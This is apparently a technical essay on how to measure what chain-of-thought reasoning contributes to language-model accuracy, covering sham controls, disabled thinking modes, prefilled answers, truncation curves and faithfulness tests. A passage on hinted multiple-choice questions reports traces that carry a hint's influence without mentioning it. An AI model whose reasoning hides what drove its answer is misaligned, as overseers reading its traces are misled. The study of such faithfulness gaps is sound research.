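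Dots used in place of a chain of thought might have lowered the model's accuracy because they were strange, or irrelevant prose might have raised it by happening to mention something relevant. Any points the model loses because of this sham text increase the measured difference between the real chain of thought and the sham, and reduce the difference between the sham and no chain of thought by the same amount. A researcher who reports these two differences should therefore name the sham in the result, as in "14 points more than irrelevant prose of the same length".

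Small differences in wording can change a model's score a great deal. Garcia replaced the answer line in worked solutions with a placeholder sentence and kept all the working. Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 41% when the placeholder was "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." and 90% when it was a more neutral sentence. With the first placeholder, 58 of the model's 100 answers had their sign reversed.

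### Shift cost and residual reasoning

Let Y₀ be the accuracy the model would have with no written reasoning and an input it was used to. The true total effect is then Y(own) − Y₀. A real control run may fall below Y₀ because of shift cost or rise above it because of residual reasoning:

Y(control) = Y₀ − shift cost + residual reasoning.

Subtracting this from Y(own) gives

measured effect = true effect + shift cost − residual reasoning,

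with every term in points of accuracy. The two biases push in opposite directions, and one control run supplies one equation with three unknowns. A measured effect of 16 points fits a true effect of 16 with no bias, a true effect of 10 with a shift cost of 6, or a true effect of 22 with 6 points of residual reasoning. More questions would shrink the random error but leave this ambiguity as it is.

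Experiments on image classifiers show how large a shift cost can get. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, took a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on pictures altered the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The altered pictures still held enough information for most of the original performance, so the missing pixels alone can't explain the drop. The retrained networks may have learned to use different clues, so the 63-point recovery is not an exact measure of the first network's shift cost. A request for a short answer is also much less unfamiliar to a language model than a nearly blank picture is to an image classifier.

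Text that reads well can still be unfamiliar to a model. In a pilot for *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, models checked 335 wordier rewrites of reasoning traces token by token and rejected every one at the first token. Evidently, the rewrites didn't begin the way the models would have begun them. The test didn't measure how much this lowered accuracy.

Two controls with opposite weaknesses can bound the true effect. The measured effect is at most the true one if the control doesn't lower accuracy by being unfamiliar to the model, and at least the true one if the control leaves no residual reasoning. Ariel and colleagues measured 2.7 points with a plain request and 16.0 points with an answer they began themselves. The true effect lies between those figures if the plain request was familiar to the model and the begun answer left no room for working. Both conditions need checking,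 but the range is more informative than either number.

Y₀ is hard to define for a model trained to reason before almost every answer, because the model may have no normal way of answering without a trace. Retraining it to answer directly would provide one, but would also produce a different model. The equation also treats the two biases as independent, although an odd prompt could make a model write more working than usual.

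### Questions that cannot show an effect

If a model answers 95% of a set of questions correctly without a trace, the trace can add at most 5 percentage points. Easy questions also lower the average effect. If the model can answer 70% of the questions unaided and a trace raises its accuracy by 30 points on the rest, the measured effect over the whole set is 9 points.

Garcia calls this the question-solvability confound and recommends a question-only run before any experiment that corrupts a trace. On the GSM8K questions in the corruption test, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 6% from the question alone and 97% with a worked solution, so corrupting the solution could have lowered the score substantially. Without such a gap, a finding that corruption does no harm is uninformative, like a null result from a drug trial that lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective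 drug from an ineffective one.

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, then had another model replace one word of each trace with its opposite. On questions that mainly required knowledge, this noticeably lowered the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, for which far less training text exists. The likely reason is that the models could recall more of the answers in English. Only 35% of Yoruba runs produced a usable trace and answer, compared with 97% of English runs, so the Yoruba cases may be unusual.

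Questions that are too hard have the same drawback. Bulut classed 84 of the 178 combinations as unsolved, and in another 43 the model could already solve the problem continuing from the first 16 tokens of its trace. The count of one in 178 is therefore weaker evidence about the value of partial traces than it seems.

An experimenter can select questions of medium difficulty, but should use separate runs for selecting them and for measuring the effect. If the selected questions are those the model got wrong in the control run, Y(none) is zero by construction, and some of the measured gain will be due to chance.

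### Changed answers

Some researchers count how many answers change when they remove the trace. If the trace corrects 15 answers in 100 and makes 10 others wrong, they count 25 changes, although the trace raises accuracy by only 5 points.

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by the share of answers that were unchanged, and treated a high share as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this with three families of openly available models. They found a similar pattern in some families, but suspected that weak models often kept the same answer because they favoured a particular letter. They therefore divided the share by how often the model, answering without a trace, chose the same letter again after they shuffled the options.

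Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the measure before this correction (R² = 0.025) and 74% after it. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure was a poor guide to faithfulness, since it would label accurate models unfaithful almost by definition.

The correction probably produced part of that link. It divides a model's score by how often the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. With four options, a model that answers every question correctly picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so the correction multiplies its score by about four. The score of a model that always chooses A doesn't change. The objection holds even without the correction, because a model that is right 90% of the time both with and without a trace must give the same answer to at least 80% of the questions, whatever its traces are like.

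### Contribution and faithfulness

A trace can be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer without contributing to accuracy, as when the model correctly describes an easy calculation it didn't need to write down. A trace can also contribute to accuracy while leaving out an important influence on the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, examined such omissions. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for instance that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and looked at the cases where the model switched to that option. In every setting with their three main models, at least 80% of the traces did not acknowledge the hint. They then measured two routes by which it could have worked. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and trace c, and let a subscript h mark the version with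 the hint:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The indirect effect is measured by giving the model the original question with the trace it wrote after seeing the hint. For the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the traces carried the hint's influence even though they did not mention it. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) had earlier used the same kind of analysis, changing either the question or the trace while holding the other fixed.

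Zaman and Srivastava call these traces incomplete and object to calling them unfaithful. That distinction is reasonable for someone studying how the model works, but it helps little if someone is reading the traces to find out what influenced the answer. Their automated judge often erred when detecting mentions of the hint, although their comparisons with other faithfulness tests still held when they kept only traces containing none of the hint's words.

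The same two researchers checked seven measures of faithfulness in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025). They edited a model's knowledge in two ways that led to the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version would say no because she is a researcher, and the other because she is a lawyer. A good measure should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the edit. All seven, including the four tests from Lanham and colleagues, often did no better than chance, so a measure of what a trace contributes can't be used to measure its faithfulness.

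### Whether the four standard tests agree

Resck and colleagues applied versions of all four tests to the same traces. They kept only the first third, replaced every character with a dot, inserted a one-word mistake, or paraphrased the first three quarters and let the model finish. They then estimated how the models' reliance on the trace changed with the amount of text available in each language.

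The table gives the change for each tenfold increase in text. A negative number means the models relied *more* on their traces in languages with less text, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant trend. The probability columns use the drop in the original answer's log probability. The other two use the share of answers that changed, in percentage points.

| Test | Knowledge, probability | Reasoning, probability | Knowledge, changed answers | Reasoning, changed answers |
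|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | −0.08 | 0.24* | 1.3 | 1.4* |
| Dots | −0.15* | 0.08 | −0.2 | 2.3* |
| Inserted mistake | −0.16* | 0.01 | −1.4* | −0.2 |
| Paraphrase | −0.22* | −0.03 | −1.2* | −1.5* |

On knowledge questions, three tests agree when scored by probability, and truncation shows no clear trend. Only two agree when scored by counting changed answers. On reasoning questions, truncation and dots indicate less reliance on the chain of thought in languages with less text, while paraphrasing indicates more. The study reports correlations of at least 0.67, but these compare different ways of scoring the same test, not different tests. The exact slopes are uncertain because the study covers only eight languages.

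The four tests answer different questions, so some disagreement is to be expected, and averaging them into one score would mix those answers together. Truncation and dots test how well a model answers without its reasoning, while an inserted mistake tests whether it follows reasoning that has gone wrong. Paraphrasing is harder to classify. Lanham and colleagues took a changed answer after a paraphrase as a sign that the wording carried hidden information and the reasoning was therefore less faithful. But the paraphrases in the newer study altered much of the text and changed 16% of answers, compared with 8% for inserted mistakes, so Resck and colleagues treated them as another form of corruption.

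### Matching the control to the question

| Question | Difference to measure | Control | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does permission to reason add? | Y(own) − Y(none) | Answer-only condition | Working hidden in the answer, or an unfamiliar prompt |
| What does the content add at equal length? | Y(own) − Y(sham) | Text of the same length that doesn't help solve the problem | Strange text inflates the effect |
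| What do extra positions add? | Y(filler) − Y(none) | Nothing between question and answer | Strange filler cancels a real gain |
| Does the exact wording matter? | Y(own) − Y(paraphrase) | The same steps in other words | The paraphrase changes the steps |
| What does one step add? | Y(own) − Y(own without the step) | The trace without that step, followed by an immediate answer | The step also states the answer |
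| Is this partial trace better than new reasoning? | Success when continuing − success when restarting | A fresh start with the same total number of tokens | Too few attempts per problem |
| Does the trace describe how the model reached its answer? | Direct and indirect effects of a known influence | The same question without that influence | The trace carries the influence without mentioning it |

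## Switching reasoning off: disabled modes, empty traces and false statements of completion

Measuring the total effect of reasoning, Y(own) − Y(none), requires a run in which the model answers without writing out any reasoning. Experimenters commonly request this in five ways.

| Method | What the experimenter supplies | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in no-thinking mode | `thinking: {type: "disabled"}` for Anthropic's Claude models, or a reasoning effort of `"none"` for OpenAI's GPT models | A setting in the request |
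| Direct instruction | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." | The user's message |
| Empty thinking block | The marker that opens a thinking block, followed immediately by the marker that closes it | The start of the model's output |
| False statement of completion | The same two markers, with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." between them | The start of the model's output |
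| Prefilled answer | "Answer:" or `The answer is \boxed{` | The start of the model's output |

The `\boxed{` is a typesetting command that models often use to mark a final answer.

A built-in non-thinking mode can use the same text as an empty thinking block. Tan, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Zero-Step Thinking* that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, two openly available model families, switch thinking off with a thinking block that is already closed when the model starts to write. Since their developers built this in, these models should have been trained on such text, but a model that has only learned to fill the block may not have been.

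### What closed models still allow

As of December 2026, reasoning can't be switched off in the strongest closed models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject a request that sets the effort to "none", and GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't support that value either. The older GPT-5.5 still accepts it. Anthropic keeps thinking always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5 as models that can run without it, although Opus 5 can do so only at an effort of "high" or below. The newest models still offer lower effort settings, but comparing low effort with high effort measures only what extra reasoning adds, not the total effect of reasoning.

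Anthropic's models have also rejected prefills since version 4.6, and Anthropic's *migration guide* confirms that the restriction carried over from Opus 5 to Fable 5. Experimenters therefore can't prefill an empty reasoning block, a false statement that reasoning is complete, or an answer. They can still ask Fable 5.2 to answer directly, but the model may think at length before giving a one-word reply.

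Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are easier to work with. The hosting company T-Systems lists a setting that turns reasoning off for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 and Mistral Small 4. Another host, Tinfoil, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always reason. Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can write any prefill, whatever settings the hosts offer.

A setting may also fail to do what its name suggests. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* states that GPT-5.1 performs no reasoning when the effort is "none". In a forum post, *Reasoning_effort”: “none" is not being respected (gpt 5.1)*, a user described using this setting to request eight responses of at most 100 tokens each. All eight came back empty, and the bill showed 800 reasoning tokens. A single complaint may reflect a temporary fault, but researchers can easily check whether the model reasoned,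 because OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens even though it hides their text.

### What a false statement of completion removes

In the best-known experiment with a fabricated block, *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) began the output of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with a block containing only "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." This 32-billion-parameter model was trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model. They tested it on three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), the harder OlympiadBench, the programming test LiveCodeBench, and two sets of theorems to prove in a formal language (MiniF2F and ProofNet).

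With no limit on length, the model wrote 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens after the false statement but proved about as many theorems as before. On the other five tasks, it was less accurate on a single attempt, but caught up when Ma and colleagues gave it many attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

The experimenters then limited both conditions to similar numbers of tokens. At about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, the model scored 51.3% after the false statement and 28.9% with normal thinking. The limit hurt the normal runs badly. When one reached it, the experimenters closed the thinking block and added "Final Answer:", so the model often had to answer from the opening of a much longer solution. They set this limit slightly below the average length of the runs with the false statement, and individual runs in that condition could exceed it on hard problems. The 22-point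 lead shows that the model answers more accurately from a short, complete solution than from the beginning of a long one.

The model still reasoned after the fabricated block, so its result does not show that it can manage without reasoning. One AIME problem gives two numbers x and y, both greater than 1, with log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10, and asks for xy. With normal thinking, the model wrote 6,099 tokens. After the false statement, it wrote 373 tokens containing an ordinary chain of thought, in which it simplified both equations, used the fact that log_x(y) and log_y(x) are reciprocals, arrived at 50 = 2xy and answered 25.

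Ma and colleagues therefore measured what the thinking block adds to a written solution. If a model scored 90% with a block and a solution, 75% with the solution alone and 40% with a bare answer, their comparison would give 15 points, while the total effect of reasoning would be 50. The prompts also differed in their published examples. The normal prompt told the model to think carefully and reason step by step, while the other asked for an answer without any thinking process, so some of the difference may come from the change in instructions.

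### When the model starts thinking again

Even after a false statement of completion, some responses are much longer than a short solution. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, used the same sentence and found that models resumed the exploratory reasoning that normally belongs inside the thinking block in 42.6% of responses on AIME 2024 and 9.4% on MATH500, an easier set. One model with 7 billion parameters still wrote an average of 3,546 tokens per AIME problem.

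Zhang and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 256 times. With normal thinking, at least one attempt succeeded on 86.4% of problems, averaged across four problem sets. After the false statement, the average was 85.0%, but it fell to 75.0% once they excluded the attempts in which the model had resumed thinking. On AIME 2024, the same exclusion lowered the figure from 73.3% to 46.7%.

They conclude that the resumed reasoning explains much of the no-thinking condition's success. This is plausible, but the exclusion exaggerates the effect. Removing 42.6% of the attempts leaves about 147 of the original 256 per problem, which gives fewer chances of a correct answer even if the resumed reasoning was useless.

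Tan and colleagues tested a fabricated block on three sizes of the same model family, including the 32-billion-parameter model that Ma and colleagues used. The table compares two of the sizes. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Task | 7B: tokens, normal → fabricated block | 7B: accuracy | 32B: tokens, normal → fabricated block | 32B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
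| GSM8K | 1,687 → 268 | 92.3% → 87.6% | 1,453 → 1,280 | 95.8% → 95.9% |
| MATH-500 | 4,100 → 781 | 93.0% → 78.0% | 3,462 → 3,550 | 94.0% → 94.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 15,024 → 1,352 | 40.0% → 26.7% | 11,155 → 13,933 | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8,447 → 688 | 47.5% → 19.2% | 6,690 → 6,576 | 62.1% → 62.6% |

The block cut the smaller model's output by more than 80% on every task. The larger model wrote about as much as before, and on AIME 2025 it wrote a quarter more. Its stable accuracy isn't evidence about the value of reasoning, because hardly any reasoning was missing. Ma and colleagues had got much shorter outputs from this model, perhaps because they also asked for a direct answer in the user's message. Researchers therefore can't assume that a fabricated block from a published study will suppress reasoning in a new setup, even with the same model.

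### Three measures of what remains

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much visible reasoning remains when an experimenter tries to turn it off. They divided each response into the final answer and the text before it, T, and scored T in three ways.

The **empty-thinking rate** is the share of responses that contain a readable answer and nothing else. The **question–pre-answer relevance** estimates how closely T relates to the question Q. A separate model converts both texts into vectors φ(Q) and φ(T), and the score is

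relevance = 0 if T is empty, and otherwise the cosine of the angle between φ(Q) and φ(T).

The **explicit inference rate** is the share of responses in which T contains at least one step of reasoning towards the answer, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 labelled each response given only the question and T, not the model or condition that produced it. Five people also labelled a sample of 600 responses, and their labels matched GPT-5.5's 98.8% of the time on average.

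The relevance score is the weakest of the three measures. For a question about American military spending, the phrase "The correct answer is:" scored 0.31 although it has no content, and a short statement of the relevant figures scored 0.90. Neither score measures whether the model inferred anything. Lei and colleagues base their conclusions about reasoning on the other two.

They compared six settings:

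| Setting | Thinking mode | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | On | None |
| Thinking off | Off | None |
| Step by step | Off | "Think step by step." |
| Soft limit | Off | "A very short lead-in is allowed, but do not explain." |
| Strict limit | Off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Prefilled answer | Off | `The answer is \boxed{` at the start of the model's output |

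The tests covered six models and three kinds of question: yes/no, multiple choice, and open-ended mathematics from GSM8K and the harder MATH. With thinking off and no added text, an average of 5% of yes/no responses contained explicit inference, compared with 46% of multiple-choice responses and 99.7% of open-ended ones. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, the open-ended figure was 99.9%. The strict limit lowered the three averages to 0.1%, 5% and 62%.

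On open-ended mathematics, turning off the built-in thinking mode is not a valid control for reasoning. Qwen3-32B scored 93.1% on GSM8K with thinking on and 93.4% with it off, but none of its responses with thinking off gave only the answer. On MATH, it scored 59.1% with thinking on and 72.3% with it off. This makes reasoning look harmful, but the likely cause is the 4,096-token limit on the thinking runs, which would have cut off many long solutions.

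The mode works much better on yes/no questions. On StrategyQA, which requires combining several facts, all of Qwen3-32B's thinking-off responses were answer-only. The model scored 71.3% with thinking off and 81.5% with it on. This difference of about 10 points is a reasonable estimate of the total effect.

### Missing reasoning or a strict prompt?

On open-ended questions, the strict limit raised the share of answer-only responses from nearly zero to roughly 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. These are averages over the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled. The results for each model help explain the fall. Accuracy changes in the table are in percentage points relative to thinking off.

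| Model | GSM8K: answer-only | GSM8K: change in accuracy | MATH: answer-only | MATH: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | +0.1 | 2% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | −49.0 | 27% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | −25.1 | 61% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 100% | −28.5 |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B almost always ignored the instruction and kept their accuracy, so the strict wording evidently does little to lower accuracy when a model keeps reasoning. Nearly all of the average loss comes from the three models that complied.

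Trial statisticians face a similar situation when some patients don't take the treatment they were assigned. They divide the difference between the groups by the share of patients who complied, which estimates the effect in those patients. Applied to the three compliant models, this gives

loss per answer-only response = loss in accuracy / share of answer-only responses.

The result is a loss of 53 points for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, 29 for DeepSeek and 23 for GPT-5.4. On MATH, the losses are 23, 28 and 29 points respectively. The 15-point average therefore understates what these models lost when they answered directly, because many of the responses it includes still contained working.

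The calculation assumes that the instruction affects accuracy only by removing reasoning. Yes/no questions offer a partial check, because most models answered them with little or no working even before the strict limit. For the same five models, the instruction changed accuracy on those questions by between −1.0 and +1.5 points. The instruction itself seems to do almost no harm there, so missing reasoning is probably the main cause of the loss in mathematics. But giving a bare number for a hard problem may be much less familiar to a model than answering yes or no, and these data can't rule out an additional loss that occurs only in that case.

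Gemini 3 Flash's results are a reason not to treat the instruction as neutral. The model's lowest setting turns reasoning only nearly off, and none of its responses met the test for answer-only under either condition. Yet the strict limit, which was intended to remove reasoning, raised accuracy by 11 points on GSM8K and 13 on MATH. The instruction may have made the answers easier for the scoring program to read.

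### Writing the answer's first words

A prefilled answer gives the model no room to work before answering, so it should leave the least residual reasoning. Lei and colleagues tested this method on four open-weight models. Average accuracy was lower than with thinking off by 9 points on yes/no questions, 18 on multiple choice and 51 on open-ended mathematics.

Some of that loss comes from malformed answers rather than the lack of reasoning. In a third of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's responses, the answer box was empty, unclosed or unreadable. Across the four models, the box was malformed in 6.9% of yes/no responses, 11.6% of multiple-choice responses and 5.7% of open-ended ones. If all of those answers would otherwise have been correct, malformed boxes would explain at most 7 of the 9 points lost on yes/no questions, 12 of the 18 on multiple choice and 6 of the 51 in mathematics. The prefill is a poor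 control for short factual questions but a more defensible one for mathematics, provided the experimenter reports malformed answers separately. These figures are approximate because the prefill runs used a different version of DeepSeek and smaller samples for some models.

Even with a prefill, models can still reason in their responses. One model wrote the calculation inside the box: 170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160. Others answered first and reasoned afterwards. For example, when asked whether a certain crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress, Qwen3-235B answered yes, compared the sizes, and changed its answer to no. In 17% of open-ended responses, the content of a later box differed from that of the first. Lei and colleagues scored only the first answer, so later reasoning could not improve the result.

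For a model that rejects prefills, the nearest substitute is to put the answer's opening words at the end of the user's message. This barely worked in a test on Qwen3-32B, which went back to writing out its working on every GSM8K question and scored 93.6%.

### A trained mode and an improvised block

The previous section's equation, measured effect = true effect + shift cost − residual reasoning, helps compare a built-in mode with a block the experimenter makes up.

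Switching reasoning off with a built-in mode should cause little performance loss from distribution shift, because the developer prepared the model for that mode. The main bias comes from reasoning that the model still does, which has a slight effect on yes/no questions and a very large one on open-ended mathematics. If both conditions have adequate token limits, the measured difference can serve as a lower bound on the true effect.

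Both biases can affect an improvised block. Ma and colleagues published worked solutions that show residual reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues counted cases of resumed thinking. There is also evidence that the shift lowers accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, the 7-billion-parameter model tested by Tan and colleagues fell to 19.2% and an even smaller one to 18.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The set is small enough that chance could explain a few points, but scores this low suggest that some responses contained no usable answer. Since the two biases push in opposite directions and vary with model size, an improvised block gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

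A built-in mode is therefore the better starting point where one exists. For open-ended questions, it also needs a strict instruction, and a prefilled answer on the same questions can give a rough upper bound. Where only an improvised block is possible, it is safer to describe the result as the contribution of the thinking block.

### Checking that a run is answer-only

The following checks use little more than the saved responses.

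1. Save each response in full, including any text after the answer, along with the count of hidden reasoning tokens. If that count is above zero, the response is not answer-only, however short it looks.

2. Calculate the share of answer-only responses separately for each question format. Lei and colleagues rewrote the same numerical questions in three formats for Qwen3-32B with thinking off. It gave answer-only responses to 62.5% of the yes/no versions, 10.5% of the multiple-choice versions and none of the open-ended ones. An average over a mixed benchmark would hide this.

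3. Have a judge who doesn't know the condition look for inference in the remaining text, and check a sample by hand. The answer-only share is not enough by itself. Under the soft limit, Qwen3-32B gave no answer-only responses on GSM8K, but its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 51.8%, which suggests that brief lead-ins had replaced much of the working.

4. Look for calculations inside the answer, score the first answer given, and count malformed answers as a separate category.

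5. Keep every response in the main analysis. Models tend to resume reasoning on hard problems, so dropping those responses leaves an easier set of questions. A second analysis can then divide the loss by the share of answer-only responses.

6. Run the control on questions that the model already answers without any working. A fall in accuracy there is an estimate of the shift cost.

If more than a few percent of the responses still contain inference, "reduced reasoning" is a more accurate name for the condition than "no reasoning". None of these checks can detect calculation inside the model that never appears as text, but this is not a problem because Y(none) is meant to include whatever the model can work out without writing it down.

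## Cutting the trace short

An answer-only run removes the whole trace. An experimenter can also keep only the beginning of a trace, force the model to answer from it, and repeat this with longer and longer portions. Plotting the results gives a truncation curve. Lanham and colleagues drew such curves in 2023 for traces of about four sentences, and researchers now draw them for the much longer traces of reasoning models.

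### Drawing the curve

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used a procedure that suits most open-weight reasoning models:

1. Let the model answer normally and save its trace.
2. Split the trace into n sentences.
3. For every i from 0 to n, build the sequence X(i) = question + opening marker + first i sentences + closing marker + suffix. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the suffix was "Therefore, the final answer is \boxed{".
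4. Let the model complete the answer, always taking the most probable next token and stopping after 64 tokens at most.
5. Plot the results against i/n, the fraction of the trace kept.

X(0) is an answer-only condition with a prefilled answer. X(n) contains the whole trace but ends with the same suffix, so the two ends of the curve differ only in the reasoning. If an ordinary run replaced X(n), the curve would also include the effect of forcing the answer.

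Forcing an answer at every sentence boundary in a 144-sentence trace takes 145 answers, so many researchers cut at a few fixed fractions instead. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of each trace, and found similar trends when they cut by sentence or by number of tokens.

The vertical axis can show either accuracy or agreement with the model's full-trace answer, and the two can differ a great deal. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) forced a forecasting model to answer without reasoning. Its answer matched its usual one on 67% of test questions, so reasoning changed about a third of the answers but raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

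An average curve can also misrepresent how individual answers form. Suppose ten traces each switch abruptly from a wrong answer to the right one, the first after 5% of its length, the next after 15%, and so on up to 95%. Average accuracy rises steadily, although no trace improved gradually. A study should therefore report both the average and where each trace switches.

### When the answer becomes fixed

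Scalena and colleagues looked for these switches in three open-weight models, using two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and the science questions in GPQA Diamond. They measured a model's confidence at each cut as the probability it gave to the first token of its answer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, confidence was usually close to its level with either no trace or the whole trace. The largest rise in confidence at a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

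They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. On average, it came after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 26B and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the set of questions. Before this boundary, the models sometimes favoured a different answer with considerable confidence and later dropped it.

These figures describe a selected group of traces. Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace whose question the model answered correctly from X(0), and every trace that raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also excluded traces where the first token of the answer was ambiguous, as when 49 begins with the token "4", which also begins 420.

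The exclusions make sense for finding when an answer forms, because a question that needs no reasoning has no switch to find. But they also guarantee that accuracy is zero at the left-hand end of the curve. If a model can answer 60 of 100 questions without its trace and 30 more with it, a curve drawn from those 30 climbs from 0% to 100%, while the trace adds only 30 points over the full set. Measuring the total effect requires keeping all the questions.

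The exclusions may also explain an apparent disagreement about the effect of difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) kept easy questions when testing two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On exam questions from MMLU, which mostly test recall, forced answers often matched the final answer from the start of the trace. On GPQA Diamond, they started near chance and improved gradually. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than the task, but they had already removed the questions whose answers are most likely to be fixed at the start.

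### What an early answer leaves open

If the curve is flat after 40% of the trace, forcing the model to answer at that point would produce its final answer. The model might not have stopped there by itself, and the trace up to that point could not establish that later steps would leave the answer unchanged. The experimenter knows this only because the model has already generated the rest of the trace.

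In one DeepSeek-R1 trace, stopping at the first sign of high confidence would have produced a wrong answer. The question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, and Boppana and colleagues used a probe of the model's internal activity to track which answer it was heading towards. The probe initially pointed to the answer that is right for Python 2, and its confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer.

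Scalena and colleagues tested the text on each side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. They added or subtracted up to 5 from a random share of the numbers, then forced the model to answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers altered up to the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

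The researchers conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer. The first row supports this better than the second, where altering the later text changed 28% of the answers. The model evidently still uses that text, perhaps because the text often repeats the answer. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers left the correct opening in place when they altered the later numbers, but removed everything after the opening when they altered it.

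Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the forced answer may be misleading. The suffix pushes the model to commit when it might have kept reasoning, and later steps may have effects that a single answer doesn't show, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing it for a follow-up question.

### Running out of tokens

With closed models, an experimenter can't interrupt a trace and continue it from there. They can only limit the number of tokens, which can produce very different results.

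*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens each of four models used on mathematics problems, then limited each model to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems with a shortened trace and 53% when told to answer directly. Gemini 3 Flash solved 17% with a shortened trace and 67% with no reasoning.

The models also differed widely. At the 30% limit, Grok 4.1 scored 80–90%, depending on whether it reasoned in code, in comments or in ordinary prose. GPT-5.1 scored 10–27% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7–47%.

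Su and colleagues' method, as described, has no step that closes an unfinished trace and asks for an answer. A model that reaches the limit halfway through its working gives no answer, which presumably counts as wrong. They suggest instead that an unfinished trace leaves the model in an inconsistent state and misleads it. That may happen sometimes, but missing answers fit Gemini's results better. When Gemini had to reason in comments, it scored 0% at both the 30% and 50% limits, and it is hard to believe that partial reasoning misled it on every problem, including those it could solve directly.

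Wu and colleagues, who did force an answer after each cut, found that accuracy mostly rose with the fraction of the trace kept. The very low scores in *Broken Chains* are therefore weak evidence that partial reasoning is worse than none. Grok's high scores are also ambiguous, because it may need fewer tokens than it normally uses, or the limit may not have restricted its hidden reasoning. Counting the tokens it used and the responses that ended without an answer would help settle this.

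Asking a model to hurry also can't replace cutting the trace, because the model then determines where its reasoning ends. Wu and colleagues inserted such a request into unfinished traces. On hard problems, some models stopped reasoning within a few tokens, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

### Reasoning after a forced end

A model may keep reasoning after the experimenter closes the thinking block. On hard problems, Wu and colleagues found that cutting the trace early could make the text after the block up to ten times longer than after a full trace. Adding the opening of a formatted answer shortened this text on mathematics problems but also lowered accuracy. On programming tasks it made little difference, because models moved their reasoning into comments in the code.

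Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied forced ends using two existing methods of stopping a trace early. DEER takes a trial answer whenever the model writes "Wait" and stops the trace if the model is at least 95% confident. DynaSoR takes a trial answer every 256 tokens and stops the trace once three in a row agree. When either method stopped a trace, the researchers inserted the end-of-thinking token and let the model write its final answer.

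Sometimes the model later wrote a second end-of-thinking token, as if it had only then finished reasoning. Koh and colleagues counted how often this happened and averaged the rates over five sets of questions.

| Model | Second end token with DEER | Second end token with DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |

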